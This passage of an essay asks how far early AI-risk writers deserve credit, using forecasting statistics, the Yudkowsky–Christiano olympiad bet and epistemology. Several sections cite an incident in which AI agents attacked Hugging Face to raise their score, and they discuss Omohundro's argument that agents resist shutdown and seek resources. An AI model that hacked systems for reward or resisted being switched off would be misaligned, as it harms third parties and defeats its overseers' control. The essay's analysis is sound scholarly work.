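Still, trusting people "much, much more" is a judgement about their skill, and the examples behind it are not a fair sample. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Askell shaped the personality of its model Claude, and Shlegeris founded Redwood Research. Matthews had little reason to remember anyone at the conference whose bold idea came to nothing. He also now works for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), which has long funded work on AI risk, although admitting a mistake so publicly counts in favour of his honesty.

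### The economist and the expensive jeans

The economist Sung Won Sohn once visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for its 250-dollar jeans. He decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005, while other economists expected both to weaken. He was right, and he came top of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of forecasters that year. In the two previous rankings he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55, as Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?*

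Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that Sohn's record was typical. They studied forecasts that about 50 economists gave the newspaper between July 2002 and July 2005, and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The analyst who predicted the most extreme outcomes correctly, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the true figures by 41.5 percent, compared with an average of 17.4 percent for the others, according to an interview with Denrell (2013), *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*.

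Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the information will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to a single clue will predict them often and therefore catch more of them. Suppose that inflation jumps in 5 out of 100 quarters. A careful forecaster predicts a jump in 3 quarters and is right twice, which leaves 1 false alarm and 3 missed jumps. A bold forecaster predicts a jump in 40 quarters and is right 4 times, which leaves 36 false alarms and 1 missed jump. The bold forecaster catches twice as many jumps but makes 37 errors, compared with 4 for the careful forecaster.

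The evidence covers only three years, which is a short record whether the forecasts were quarterly, as Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* says, or came from a survey every six months, as Keohane says. A critic on the website Daily Speculations complained that the record was short and that the result was close to automatic, because anyone who makes many extreme forecasts will have a large average error. That is roughly Denrell and Fang's own point, since the hits and the errors come from the same habit. The critic also reports a correlation of 0.53 between success with extreme forecasts and average error. Squaring it gives 0.28, so most of the difference in accuracy between forecasters had some other source. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* also has support from a formal model and two laboratory experiments.

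The comparison between economic forecasters and early AI writers is looser still. Economists forecast the same few quantities on fixed dates, so anyone can work out their average error, but the early AI writers mostly published a few long arguments. Economists who made bold forecasts were also departing from a well-informed consensus, such as the average of 50 forecasts of next year's inflation, whereas most AI researchers in 2009 had probably never examined the arguments about superintelligence. Disagreeing with those researchers was therefore a weaker sign of poor judgement than disagreeing with 50 economists about inflation.

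Denrell points out that sensible forecasts can also fail. People who thought Elvis or the Beatles were unlikely to succeed were probably right about what the data showed at the time. This would excuse someone who gave AI risk a low probability in 2015, but it would be less of an excuse for Matthews, who says his mistake was to dismiss the idea.

### One hit or two?

How much credit a correct forecast deserves depends on how many people were making bold forecasts and how often the unskilled ones get lucky. Imagine 1,000 people who each make one bold forecast. Suppose that 5 percent of them are skilled and are right 30 percent of the time, while the rest are right 2 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

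Fifteen of the 50 skilled people and 19 of the 950 others will be right. Someone who has made a correct bold forecast therefore has a 15 in 34 chance of being skilled, or about 44 percent. That is far higher than the original 5 percent, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

Suppose that everyone makes another bold forecast on an unrelated subject. On average, 4.5 of the skilled people will be right both times (50 × 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 0.38 of the others (950 × 0.02 × 0.02). Someone who is right twice therefore has about a 92 percent chance of being skilled. These probabilities depend on how common skill is among the forecasters. If only 1 percent are skilled, the chance is 13 percent after one correct forecast and 69 percent after two.

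Denrell told his interviewer that even someone with two successful bold predictions has probably just been lucky. This seems to contradict the calculation, but it could be right if people make many forecasts and we hear only about the successes. Suppose each of the 1,000 people makes 50 bold forecasts. Nearly all of the 50 skilled people will have at least two hits, but so will about 251 of the unskilled people, so someone with at least two hits has only about a 17 percent chance of being skilled. Complete lists of everyone's forecasts would easily separate the two groups, because skilled people would average 15 hits and the others one.

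The 92 percent figure also holds only if the two hits are independent, and forecasts about AI often aren't. Suppose someone decided in 2009 that more computing power and more data would keep making AI better. By 2026 they could have claimed three successful predictions: that machines would beat the best Go players, that machines would write fluent prose, and that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. All three could have come from that one good guess.

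In the example, suppose that once a person's general view of AI has proved right, their next forecast has an 80 percent chance of success whether or not they are skilled. After two correct forecasts, 12 skilled people and 15.2 others remain, so the probability of skill is still 44 percent. If skill helps somewhat with the details, so that the chances are 90 percent for skilled people and 60 percent for the others, the probability of skill rises to 54 percent. Further successes that follow automatically from the first would not change the probability, however many there were.

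Matthews's best evidence comes from three people who all expected rapid AI progress, so one correct belief may explain much of their success. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate, although they mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In a 2024 report, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews put the likely total at $650 to $700 billion. These forecasts are much better evidence than openness in 2015, because they were specific and could have failed within two years. But an investor in computer chips who had never thought about AI risk could have done equally well.

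Such a record is a good reason to take the same people seriously about how fast AI will improve, but very little reason to trust them about claims 2 to 4, which concern a powerful machine's goals. One person's success is also weaker evidence for the credibility of their whole community, since someone who joined in 2022 didn't make the forecasts that other members made in 2008.

### The forecasts people forget

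Matthews mentions one case in which similar speculation went badly wrong, that of the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists in the 1990s. Maxwell Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on the Extropians* describes how seven of them, including the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, estimated in 1995 when people would have indefinite lifespans and when machines that reproduce by consuming asteroids would exist. Neither had been achieved by 2026.

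The group matters because its members included Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky, and because Tabarrok found that much of today's debate about AI and existential risk had already taken place on its forum by 1996. Anyone who credits the group with foreseeing AI's importance should also count its failed forecasts, along with the dates Yudkowsky got wrong. But failed forecasts should be attributed to the people who made them. If members don't get credit for each other's successes, Drexler's failures shouldn't count for much against Bostrom just because they were on the same forum.

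In *Futurist predictions*, Luu tried to avoid choosing convenient examples by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and grading those whose predictions were old enough to check. They all did poorly, and Luu put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. The exact number depends on how strict the grader is. The list may also make futurists as a whole look less accurate than they are, since making wild predictions is one way for a futurist to become well known.

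*Futurism's Track Record* takes a more favourable view. It argues that futurists have been much better than educated opinion at judging what would become possible, but often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the long-term social consequences. This is an impression from reading many old technology predictions, not a systematic count. If it is right, the early writers deserve more trust on claim 1, that machines can far exceed human intelligence, than on what would happen to humanity afterwards.

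Predictions of doom have an even worse record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation. In the 19th century, some intellectuals worried that industry would collapse when the coal ran out, though the public took little notice. According to Palladium, the first such fear to become popular was that modern weapons would destroy civilisation. It spread after the First World War.

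Palladium concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately. The fear of running out of coal depended on how much coal there was and whether anything could replace it, and neither affects whether a machine would resist being switched off. A few failed predictions are also weak evidence. If five predictions each had an independent 10 percent chance of coming true, all five would fail 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). As with Bertrand Russell's argument about nuclear war, nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true.

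The record is better evidence about why people believe such predictions. Palladium asks why the public so readily expects a technological apocalypse, and that readiness is a good reason to be suspicious when a fear becomes fashionable. This reason for suspicion applies better to the alarm of 2026 than to Omohundro's paper, which few people had read in 2009.

One of the older forecasts was partly right. Between the world wars, some people predicted that aircraft would bomb cities indiscriminately and that this would destroy civilisation. The bombing happened, but civilisation survived. Whether a grader called these forecasters prophets or alarmists would depend on whether the grader looked only at the method of attack or only at the predicted result. The early AI arguments could also turn out partly right, if machines resist control but never cause a catastrophe.

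### Right for the right reasons?

A forecaster's reasons can help separate skill from luck. Someone who picks a date at random may get it right but is unlikely to be right about why. The roboticist Hans Moravec and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, are good test cases because both gave dates and reasons well before the deep learning boom.

In a 1998 article, Moravec estimated how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. He calculated that doing the work of the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so he multiplied the two and got 100 trillion instructions per second. Extrapolating from the past growth of computing power, he expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s. He also argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, and that it had seemed stuck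 for decades partly because those computers had hardly improved.

Moravec's hardware forecast was excellent. By 2022, a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do more than 80 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although an operation isn't quite the same as one of his instructions. His general reason was good too, since faster hardware turned out to be essential.

But a fast enough computer does not by itself produce a mind, as Moravec's earlier forecast shows. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that human-level intelligence would require 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010. He was right about the hardware. Virginia Tech built such a machine in 2003 for about half that price, but it showed no sign of human-level intelligence because it lacked the necessary programs.

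Moravec also compared computers with a working brain, whereas most of the computing power behind modern AI is used to train models on many machines before anyone uses them. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A single machine with the speed he specified in 1998 would have needed about a century.

He was also wrong about the order of events. In *Robot* (1999) he expected general-purpose household robots with roughly the abilities of a lizard by about 2010, then robots comparable to a mouse, a monkey and a person at ten-year intervals. GPT-4 was passing law exams in 2023, when no household robot on sale could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec deserves a lot of credit for emphasising hardware, but much less for his predictions of how intelligence would arrive. His record also gives little support to the risk arguments, because he expected machines to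 succeed humanity and welcomed this.

Legg's forecast came just before the cut-off date. In a blog post in late December 2009, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90 percent chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. In 2011 he told an interviewer that the probability was 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050, barring war or other disaster. The 2050 date is more cautious than the range he had given 18 months earlier, which ended in 2036.

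Legg expected computers to become powerful enough, and he thought neuroscientists were beginning to understand how the brain learns from rewards. He thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would be the hardest part to reproduce. He guessed that within about ten years researchers could reproduce it with the kind of layered neural network that Hinton had helped to revive, or with one of several related methods.

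This forecast matches what happened quite well. Computing power grew enormously, deep networks became the dominant method, and developers do use rewards to train their models. It mainly lacks the step that produced modern language models, training a network to predict vast amounts of human writing. In a 2023 interview, Legg put more emphasis on the growth of data and said he had formed his view after reading a book by Kurzweil around 2001. He was recalling this after ChatGPT's success, so the 2009 post is better evidence. If he remembers correctly, one of the best forecasts of the period drew on Kurzweil, whose predictions Luu graded at 7 percent.

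At the end of 2011, Legg added that he expected an impressive early version of general AI within eight years. This system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having programmers supply them. The forecast looks like a near miss. By the end of 2019, separate programs had learned each of these, but probably no single system had learned them all. DeepMind's Gato, which could chat, describe pictures and control a robot arm, appeared in 2022.

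Nobody can yet settle Legg's main forecast, because people disagree about whether human-level AI is already here. Legg foresaw this when he joked that sceptics would deny it had arrived. Even if historians eventually settle on 2028, the year he predicted, the date alone would be little evidence of skill. If 46 people each pick a different year between 2015 and 2060, one of them will be right about the year of any event in that period. Legg's naming of deep networks as a likely method is better evidence, because many AI researchers in 2009 would have chosen something else.

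Legg forecast when human-level AI would arrive, but he was far less sure how dangerous it would be. Asked in 2011 about the chance of human extinction soon after its arrival, he said he didn't know, that it might be 5 percent or 50 percent, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### Putting a number on accuracy

A forecaster who states probabilities can earn credit for being nearly right and lose it for being too confident. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for an event that either happens or doesn't is

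(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives a 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. When a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament for five competing research programmes from 2011, it used Brier scores as the official measure, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014).

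A forecaster who wants the best average score should state exactly what they believe, provided the grader counts every forecast. Suppose two people assess 20 possible disasters, one of which happens. The careful forecaster gives each disaster a 5 percent probability, and the alarmist gives each 80 percent.

| Forecaster | Score for the disaster that happened | Score for each of the other 19 | Average over all 20 |
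|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (5% each time) | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| Alarmist (80% each time) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Over all 20 disasters, the careful forecaster does far better. But people usually look up old forecasts only after something has gone wrong, and anyone who checks only the disaster that happened will judge the alarmist the better forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed the same effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. An ideal forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to each of the ideal forecaster's predictions. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was 2.51, about four times the ideal forecaster's 0.64. For the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35.

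Forecasters can learn to exaggerate if people check their forecasts only after a catastrophe. A false alarm then does them no harm, while a correct warning benefits them greatly, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out. Forecasters can also be punished for not raising an alarm. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison over the failure to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, though the scientists later won their appeal.

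The early AI writers had little to gain from exaggerating in this way, since hardly anyone was listening. But the people who judge them now can still make the mistake if they go back to the old texts only because of an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

The Brier score is not much use for comparing very small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it 5 percent scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 0.1 percent scores almost zero. If it does happen, they score about 0.90 and 0.998, although the first thought it 50 times as likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly after a catastrophe, at about 3.0 and 6.9. Lerch and colleagues credit this rule to a 1952 paper by Good, the statistician who also predicted an intelligence explosion. Neither score can show from one event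 which forecaster was better at estimating its probability.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Most of the early warnings can't be given a Brier score because they don't state a probability. Bostrom's paperclip example is compatible with a chance of 1 percent or 60 percent, and readers tend to supply whichever number fits the verdict they have already reached.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano later made a disagreement about AI precise enough to score. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in what AI could do, and Christiano expected more gradual progress. In November 2021 they looked for a question to which they would give different answers. They chose whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability above 16 percent, and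 Christiano put it below 8 percent.

Christiano published the terms in February 2022, with credit rather than money at stake. He gave a separate probability of under 4 percent that an AI would solve the hardest problem, with a rule for deciding in advance which problem that was. He also wrote that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to about 40 percent, and of a very rapid takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent.

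In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Yudkowsky came out ahead in the bet, though this is somewhat debatable because he and Christiano based the question on a challenge that asked for computer-checkable proofs, and both models wrote theirs in ordinary mathematical language. Both models failed on problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his other forecast held up.

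If we treat their limits as exact forecasts, Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky gave the result a higher probability than Christiano did, but he did not predict it.

The likelihood ratio was at least 16 to 8, or 2. Christiano had said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, which also means a doubling of the odds. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better general view of AI progress should have moved from 50 percent to about 67 percent in Yudkowsky's favour. Either model would have missed gold if it had scored one mark lower, and a result that close can't support a much larger update. The result also has almost no bearing on Yudkowsky's view that AI will kill everyone, because solving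 olympiad problems reveals very little about the goals a more powerful AI would have.

Christiano noted that a larger set of bets would have been better. Five independent wins at the same odds would give a combined likelihood ratio of 32 and take the same reader from 50 to about 97 percent. The bets would have to be on different subjects, since five bets on mathematics contests could all depend on the same advance.

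## What makes a credence justified whatever happens later?

The bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano showed whose forecast came closer to the truth, but not whether either man's credence was reasonable in 2021. Epistemologists have tried for decades to separate being right from being reasonable, mostly with simple examples about clocks, coins and barns.

### Right by accident

Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it shows the correct time. The man reasonably believes the clock is working, since most clocks are. His belief about the time is true, but it seems wrong to say he knows the time.

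Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, used beliefs that are true by accident to argue against the common view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. He reasoned well from strong evidence, but his conclusion is true because of coins he hadn't counted.

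Smith's luck means that his belief wasn't knowledge, but it was still reasonable, because any careful person with his evidence would have believed the same. The early AI writers could likewise have held a well-supported credence even if they turn out to be right because of something they never considered.

### Lucky to find the clue

A belief can depend on some luck and still be knowledge. *Review of Duncan Pritchard, Epistemic Luck* mentions a detective who stumbles across a critical clue, and nobody would say that this luck means the detective doesn't know who did it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, the philosopher Mylan Engel distinguished two kinds of luck in 1992. Evidential luck, the harmless kind, is luck in having the evidence. For example, a bank teller happens to look up just as a robber's mask slips, and she recognises the bank's president.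 She was lucky to see his face, but given what she saw, her belief that he is the robber is not true by accident. Veritic luck is luck that the belief is true, given the evidence, and Smith has this kind.

Yudkowsky was lucky to be on the same mailing list as Bostrom in 1998, when Bostrom told him that an intelligent system might have no motive to act morally. If that exchange helped to change his mind, he deserves no less credit for his later argument, because his luck in hearing the point has no bearing on whether it is true.

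Duncan Pritchard agreed in 2003 that only veritic luck is incompatible with knowledge, but he defined it differently. On his definition, a true belief is lucky if it would have been false in nearly all similar situations in which the person formed it in the same way. Russell's man, for example, would have been wrong if he had looked at the clock five minutes later.

The definition also covers Henry, who is driving through a county where a farmer has put up fake barn fronts almost everywhere. Henry happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes it is a barn, but he would have believed the same of any of the fakes. A reader in 2009 who accepted a warning about AI just because it was persuasive may have been in Henry's position, since plenty of persuasive warnings about new technologies were false. The reader needed some way to tell a sound warning from the others, such as checking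 the steps of its argument.

Avram Hiller and Ram Neta found a gap in Pritchard's definition. Suppose Smith has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Jones has no Ford, but Brown has no musical talent, so Smith's statement would be true in every similar situation. Smith is still right by luck, because he knows nothing about Brown's music. A prediction that AI will escape control or at least cause its owners trouble is safe in much the same way, since new technology nearly always causes somebody trouble. To deserve credit, the person who made the prediction must also have given a reason that helps explain why it came true.

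### Good evidence or a good method?

Gettier assumed that Smith's belief was justified, but philosophers disagree about what justification requires. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) held that an attitude towards a claim is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time. For example, nobody has any reason to think the number of ducks in the world is even rather than odd, so the justified attitude is to suspend judgement.

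Feldman and Conee also distinguished having good evidence from using it. In their example, a man called Alfred has good evidence for a conclusion but believes it because he likes how the sentence sounds. They call his belief justified but not "well-founded". The same would be true of someone who understood Omohundro's argument but believed its conclusion because they loved films about robots.

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed a rival view, reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from a great distance, because close looks are right more often. Even good reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises, so Goldman required only that it usually lead from true premises to true conclusions,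 and that the premises themselves be justified.

The two views can disagree about an amateur who reasons well in a field where such reasoning often fails. Suppose an amateur in 2009 reads *The Basic AI Drives*, checks every step, looks for objections and arrives at a credence of 70 percent in claim 3, that most goals yield dangerous instrumental goals. But when careful amateurs become 70 percent confident about machines nobody has built, suppose they are right only 15 percent of the time. (Both numbers are invented.) Neither Goldman nor Feldman and Conee wrote about percentages, but their ideas extend to them. If the amateur doesn't know about this poor record, an evidentialist can accept 70 percent because it fits what the amateur knows, while a reliabilist can reject it because the method so rarely works.

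Once the amateur learns of the record, it becomes part of the evidence, and both sides should want a figure much nearer 15 percent unless the amateur can show why this argument is better than most. In 2009 the long history of missed dates in AI forecasts was easy to find, so a reader had little excuse for ignoring it. But nobody had a record of how often arguments about the goals of superintelligent machines were right, so the two sides still disagree about those arguments.

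The reliabilist's verdict also depends on how one describes the amateur's method. "Checking an argument step by step" is fairly reliable, but "predicting from an armchair how unbuilt machines will behave" probably isn't. A description that fits only this amateur on this occasion makes the method either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable. Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* adds another choice, whether to judge a method by how well it works across a wide range of cases or in situations like this one.

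Evidentialism has a different weakness. If a demon gave someone experiences exactly like yours, but made all of them deceptive, that person's beliefs would fit the evidence as well as yours do. An evidentialist would have to call those beliefs equally justified, although nearly all of them would be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this kind of justification has no firm connection to truth.

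Reliabilism has more trouble with later events. Goldman imagined a kind but lazy demon who will soon start making people's wishes come true. If reliability means success over the long run, wishful thinking today would be a reliable method, and beliefs based on it would be justified. By the same logic, a run of accurate warnings about technology in the 2030s could justify a careless warning from 2008. That is hard to accept, so it seems better to judge the early arguments by the evidence of the time, including a method's record up to then.

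### What was the evidence worth before anyone knew it?

Anyone who tries to do this runs into a problem that Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, raised about scientific theories. Bayesians hold that a rational person revises credences by the rule

P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e)

where T is a theory and e is a piece of evidence. If the person already knows e, then P(e) is 1 and so is P(e given T). The right-hand side reduces to P(T), which means that a fact one already knows can't support a new theory. Yet in 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Other physicists found this very convincing.

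A person grading the early AI risk arguments in 2026 already knows that neural networks succeeded and that agents attacked Hugging Face, so they can't use their current credences to judge how surprising either event would have been in 2009.

An obvious remedy is to use a counterfactual credence, the probability one would have assigned to the evidence if one hadn't known it. This works well for coins. Suppose three flips produce two heads and a tail. That result had a 37.5 percent chance if the coin was fair and a 24.3 percent chance if it lands heads nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio favours a fair coin by about 1.5 to 1. After the flips the result is certain, but people sensibly still use the earlier probabilities.

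History rarely provides a clear point before a piece of evidence was known. The French astronomer Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in the middle of the 19th century, and Simon Newcomb got a much higher value around 1890. Both relied on an approximation they hadn't proved sound. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used a different method and got nearly the same value as Newcomb. Confidence in the result grew gradually, so no single earlier credence is the right one to use. Glymour also asked how far back one should go, and doubted that each of us has a credence we would have held in another period. Someone born in 2005 who now judges an AI risk argument from 2009 has no actual credence from that time to go back to.

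These doubts are serious if "what should one have believed in 2009?" is a question about the grader's own mind. But it can instead be a question about what credence the evidence available by 31 December 2009 supported, and then the grader needn't imagine having been there. A fixed cut-off date also settles which period to use, though the choice of date is partly arbitrary. A cut-off at the end of 2012, after a deep network had succeeded on ImageNet, might give a different answer.

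Glymour thought that part of the solution lay in what physicists learned in 1915, which was the connection between the old oddity and Einstein's theory. Garber developed this idea by dropping the assumption that a rational person already knows everything their beliefs imply. Howson replied in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that such solutions can't work and that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't need them.

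Whoever is right about the formal theory, people do sometimes learn by connecting facts they already know. *The Basic AI Drives* could therefore reasonably change a reader's mind without reporting any new observation. Everyone knew in 2008 that a machine can't play chess when it is off, and that people with very different aims all find money useful. Many readers probably hadn't noticed that, for similar reasons, a chess robot might try to avoid being turned off and to acquire resources.

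### Predicting a fact and explaining it later

Omohundro set out his theory of AI behaviour 18 years before the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who designs a theory in 2026 can make sure it fits the attack, which philosophers call accommodating the evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory came first. Some think only successful predictions count as support, while others think the timing is irrelevant because the theory and the facts are the same either way.

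Most people's reaction to a scientist who lies about having predicted her data suggests that prediction counts for more than accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known. *State of the field* discusses such a case and quotes the philosopher Gardner, who compared the lie to "fabricating experimental results". It is hard to see why the lie would matter so much if accommodation were just as good.

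*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) suggested that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is a fault only when the theorist fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. Suppose a scientist has ten slightly inaccurate measurements that lie roughly along a straight line. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point and still predict the next measurement badly. A straight line misses most of the points by a little but usually predicts better. On this view, a successful prediction is valuable mainly as a sign that the theorist didn't overfit, and a theorist who took other precautions deserves similar trust.

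Omohundro's 2008 paper can't be overfitted to the events of 2026, which is an advantage of the early texts, but modern readers can overfit their interpretations of it. One such interpretation is that some of OpenAI's agents had no need to protect themselves because others shared their goal. This may be true, but it was made to fit the incident afterwards, so Omohundro shouldn't get credit for predicting the incident.

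### Four tests

The examples suggest four questions to ask about an old argument:

1. Did events follow the mechanism the author argued for?
2. Would the same reasoning have worked if the details had been different?
3. Did the author answer the best objections of the time?
4. Did the author's stated confidence match the grounds?

The questions about mechanism and details help to decide whether an author whose prediction came true deserves credit for foresight or was lucky. Whether the credence was justified depends on the questions about objections and confidence, which a reader could have answered at the end of 2009. An author can therefore be wrong about the mechanism and still have held a justified credence.

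Philosophers disagree about how much an unanswered objection matters. Hilary Kornblith described a young physicist so obsessed with his own success that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection to his theory. Kornblith thought this made the physicist's belief unjustified. Feldman and Conee disagreed. They said that if the physicist notices a senior colleague objecting, he has evidence against his theory. If he notices nothing, his evidence hasn't changed and his belief is as justified as before, although he lacks intellectual integrity.

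Swinburne (2011), in *Evidence*, distinguishes whether a belief has good grounds at the time from whether it is justified over time, which also depends on how well the person investigated. In grading early AI risk arguments, this distinction helps separate authors who ignored a known objection, and so should have been less confident, from authors who investigated poorly because they never looked for objections.

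### Testing the argument about instrumental goals

Omohundro's argument does fairly well on mechanism, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to a better score. The main doubt is whether they were working out useful means or only imitating characters from human stories. If they were imitating, Omohundro, like Smith, reached a conclusion that was true for a different reason than the one he gave. Researchers could test this by training similar agents with and without those stories, and the result is provisional until they do.

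Omohundro was also wrong about the kind of machine. He expected a system that would make its goal explicit and guard it, but nobody can find a goal written down inside a language model. This mistake may matter less than it seems. The philosopher Peter Klein imagined that you believe you have an appointment on Monday because you remember your secretary telling you so on Friday, but he actually told you on Thursday. Klein thought you still know about the appointment, because the false memory is close enough to a truth that supports the same conclusion. In Omohundro's case, the nearby truth would be that systems trained to achieve goals learn to choose useful means. But nobody has shown that this weaker premise supports a conclusion about most goals.

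Omohundro's argument didn't depend much on the details of the technology, and it would have applied equally if symbolic programs or evolutionary methods had produced the first capable agents. But it did depend on somebody building agents. If companies had sold only programs that answered one question at a time, breaking into anything might never have helped those programs answer. A reader in 2009 couldn't be sure that agents would be built, though businesses had an obvious reason to want software that completes whole tasks.

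Omohundro allowed for safeguards and a few exceptions, but he didn't answer the objection that a robot with a short-lived goal has little reason to protect itself. Even if nobody had raised this objection with him, he has a weaker excuse than the physicist who heard nothing, because he could have found the flaw by examining his own example, while the physicist needed his colleague to point it out.

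His confidence was close to what his grounds supported, since he claimed only that the drives will be present unless designers counteract them. Even "will be present" was somewhat too strong for an argument that nobody had tested on a machine. The claim is testable, although a critic could object that any well-behaved machine might be one whose designers had counteracted its drives. The claim would look much weaker if developers kept getting docile, capable agents without trying to make them docile.

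### Testing the argument about self-rewriting code

The argument for explosive growth does worse. Yudkowsky expected a small team's program to rewrite its own code and leave everyone else far behind, but this has not happened so far. People still lead AI research, and each new model needs enormous amounts of hardware. Training also stores most of a language model's abilities in billions of numbers, so the model can't become much cleverer just by rewriting a short program.

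Yudkowsky's defenders can object that this describes the mechanism too narrowly. If the mechanism is "AI helps to build better AI", events match it well. Goldman had the same difficulty in deciding how broadly to describe a method, but a reasonable rule here is to use the description the author needed to reach the conclusion. Yudkowsky concluded that growth would be extremely fast, which required improvements that didn't have to wait for people or new hardware. A better defence is that he was writing about machines more capable than any that exist today, so the test may be too early.

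Yudkowsky's reactor comparison can lead to an explosion or a very slow climb, depending on how long each round of improvement takes. At his factor of 1.0006, the number of improvements per round would double in 19 minutes if each round lasted one second, but in 96 years if each round lasted a month because it required training a new model. The best reply is that the factor needn't be so close to one. With a factor of 2 and monthly rounds, the number of improvements per round would grow 4,096-fold in a year. But then the conclusion depends on the size of the factor, which Yudkowsky had no way to measure.

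Yudkowsky did better than Omohundro at answering objections. He debated Hanson in public and at length, and Hanson was one of the few critics who took the argument seriously enough to examine it. Both men had reasonable grounds for their views in 2008, so it would be outcome bias to mark Yudkowsky down because Hanson turned out to be right that AI projects would share what they learned. A fairer criticism is that the two men spent much of their time on whether one project would get far ahead of the rest, which left less room for working AI researchers' doubts about hardware and experiments. But few of those researchers had published their doubts, so the two men had little to answer.

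The argument's weakest point is its level of confidence. Good wrote "unquestionably", and Yudkowsky held the milder view that sharp jumps were more likely than not, but neither claim was based on an estimate of how large each improvement would be. Yudkowsky's reactor comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that it is probable, which is much harder to establish.

Yudkowsky had no precise theory, but neither did the people who expected gradual progress. If neither side had had any evidence, the question would have resembled the one about the number of ducks, and a credence near 50 percent would have been reasonable. But there was some evidence in 2008, since most technologies had improved through many small steps. Yudkowsky could answer that no earlier technology had designed its own successor. That is a good reason to give the historical record less weight, but it isn't evidence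 that a sharp jump was more likely.

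## What credence would have been reasonable in 2009?

The early writers' main texts don't give a probability of catastrophe, so a reader at the end of 2009 had to estimate one. A few people had published probabilities, but most of these covered all dangers to humanity combined, not AI in particular.

### What people thought the odds were

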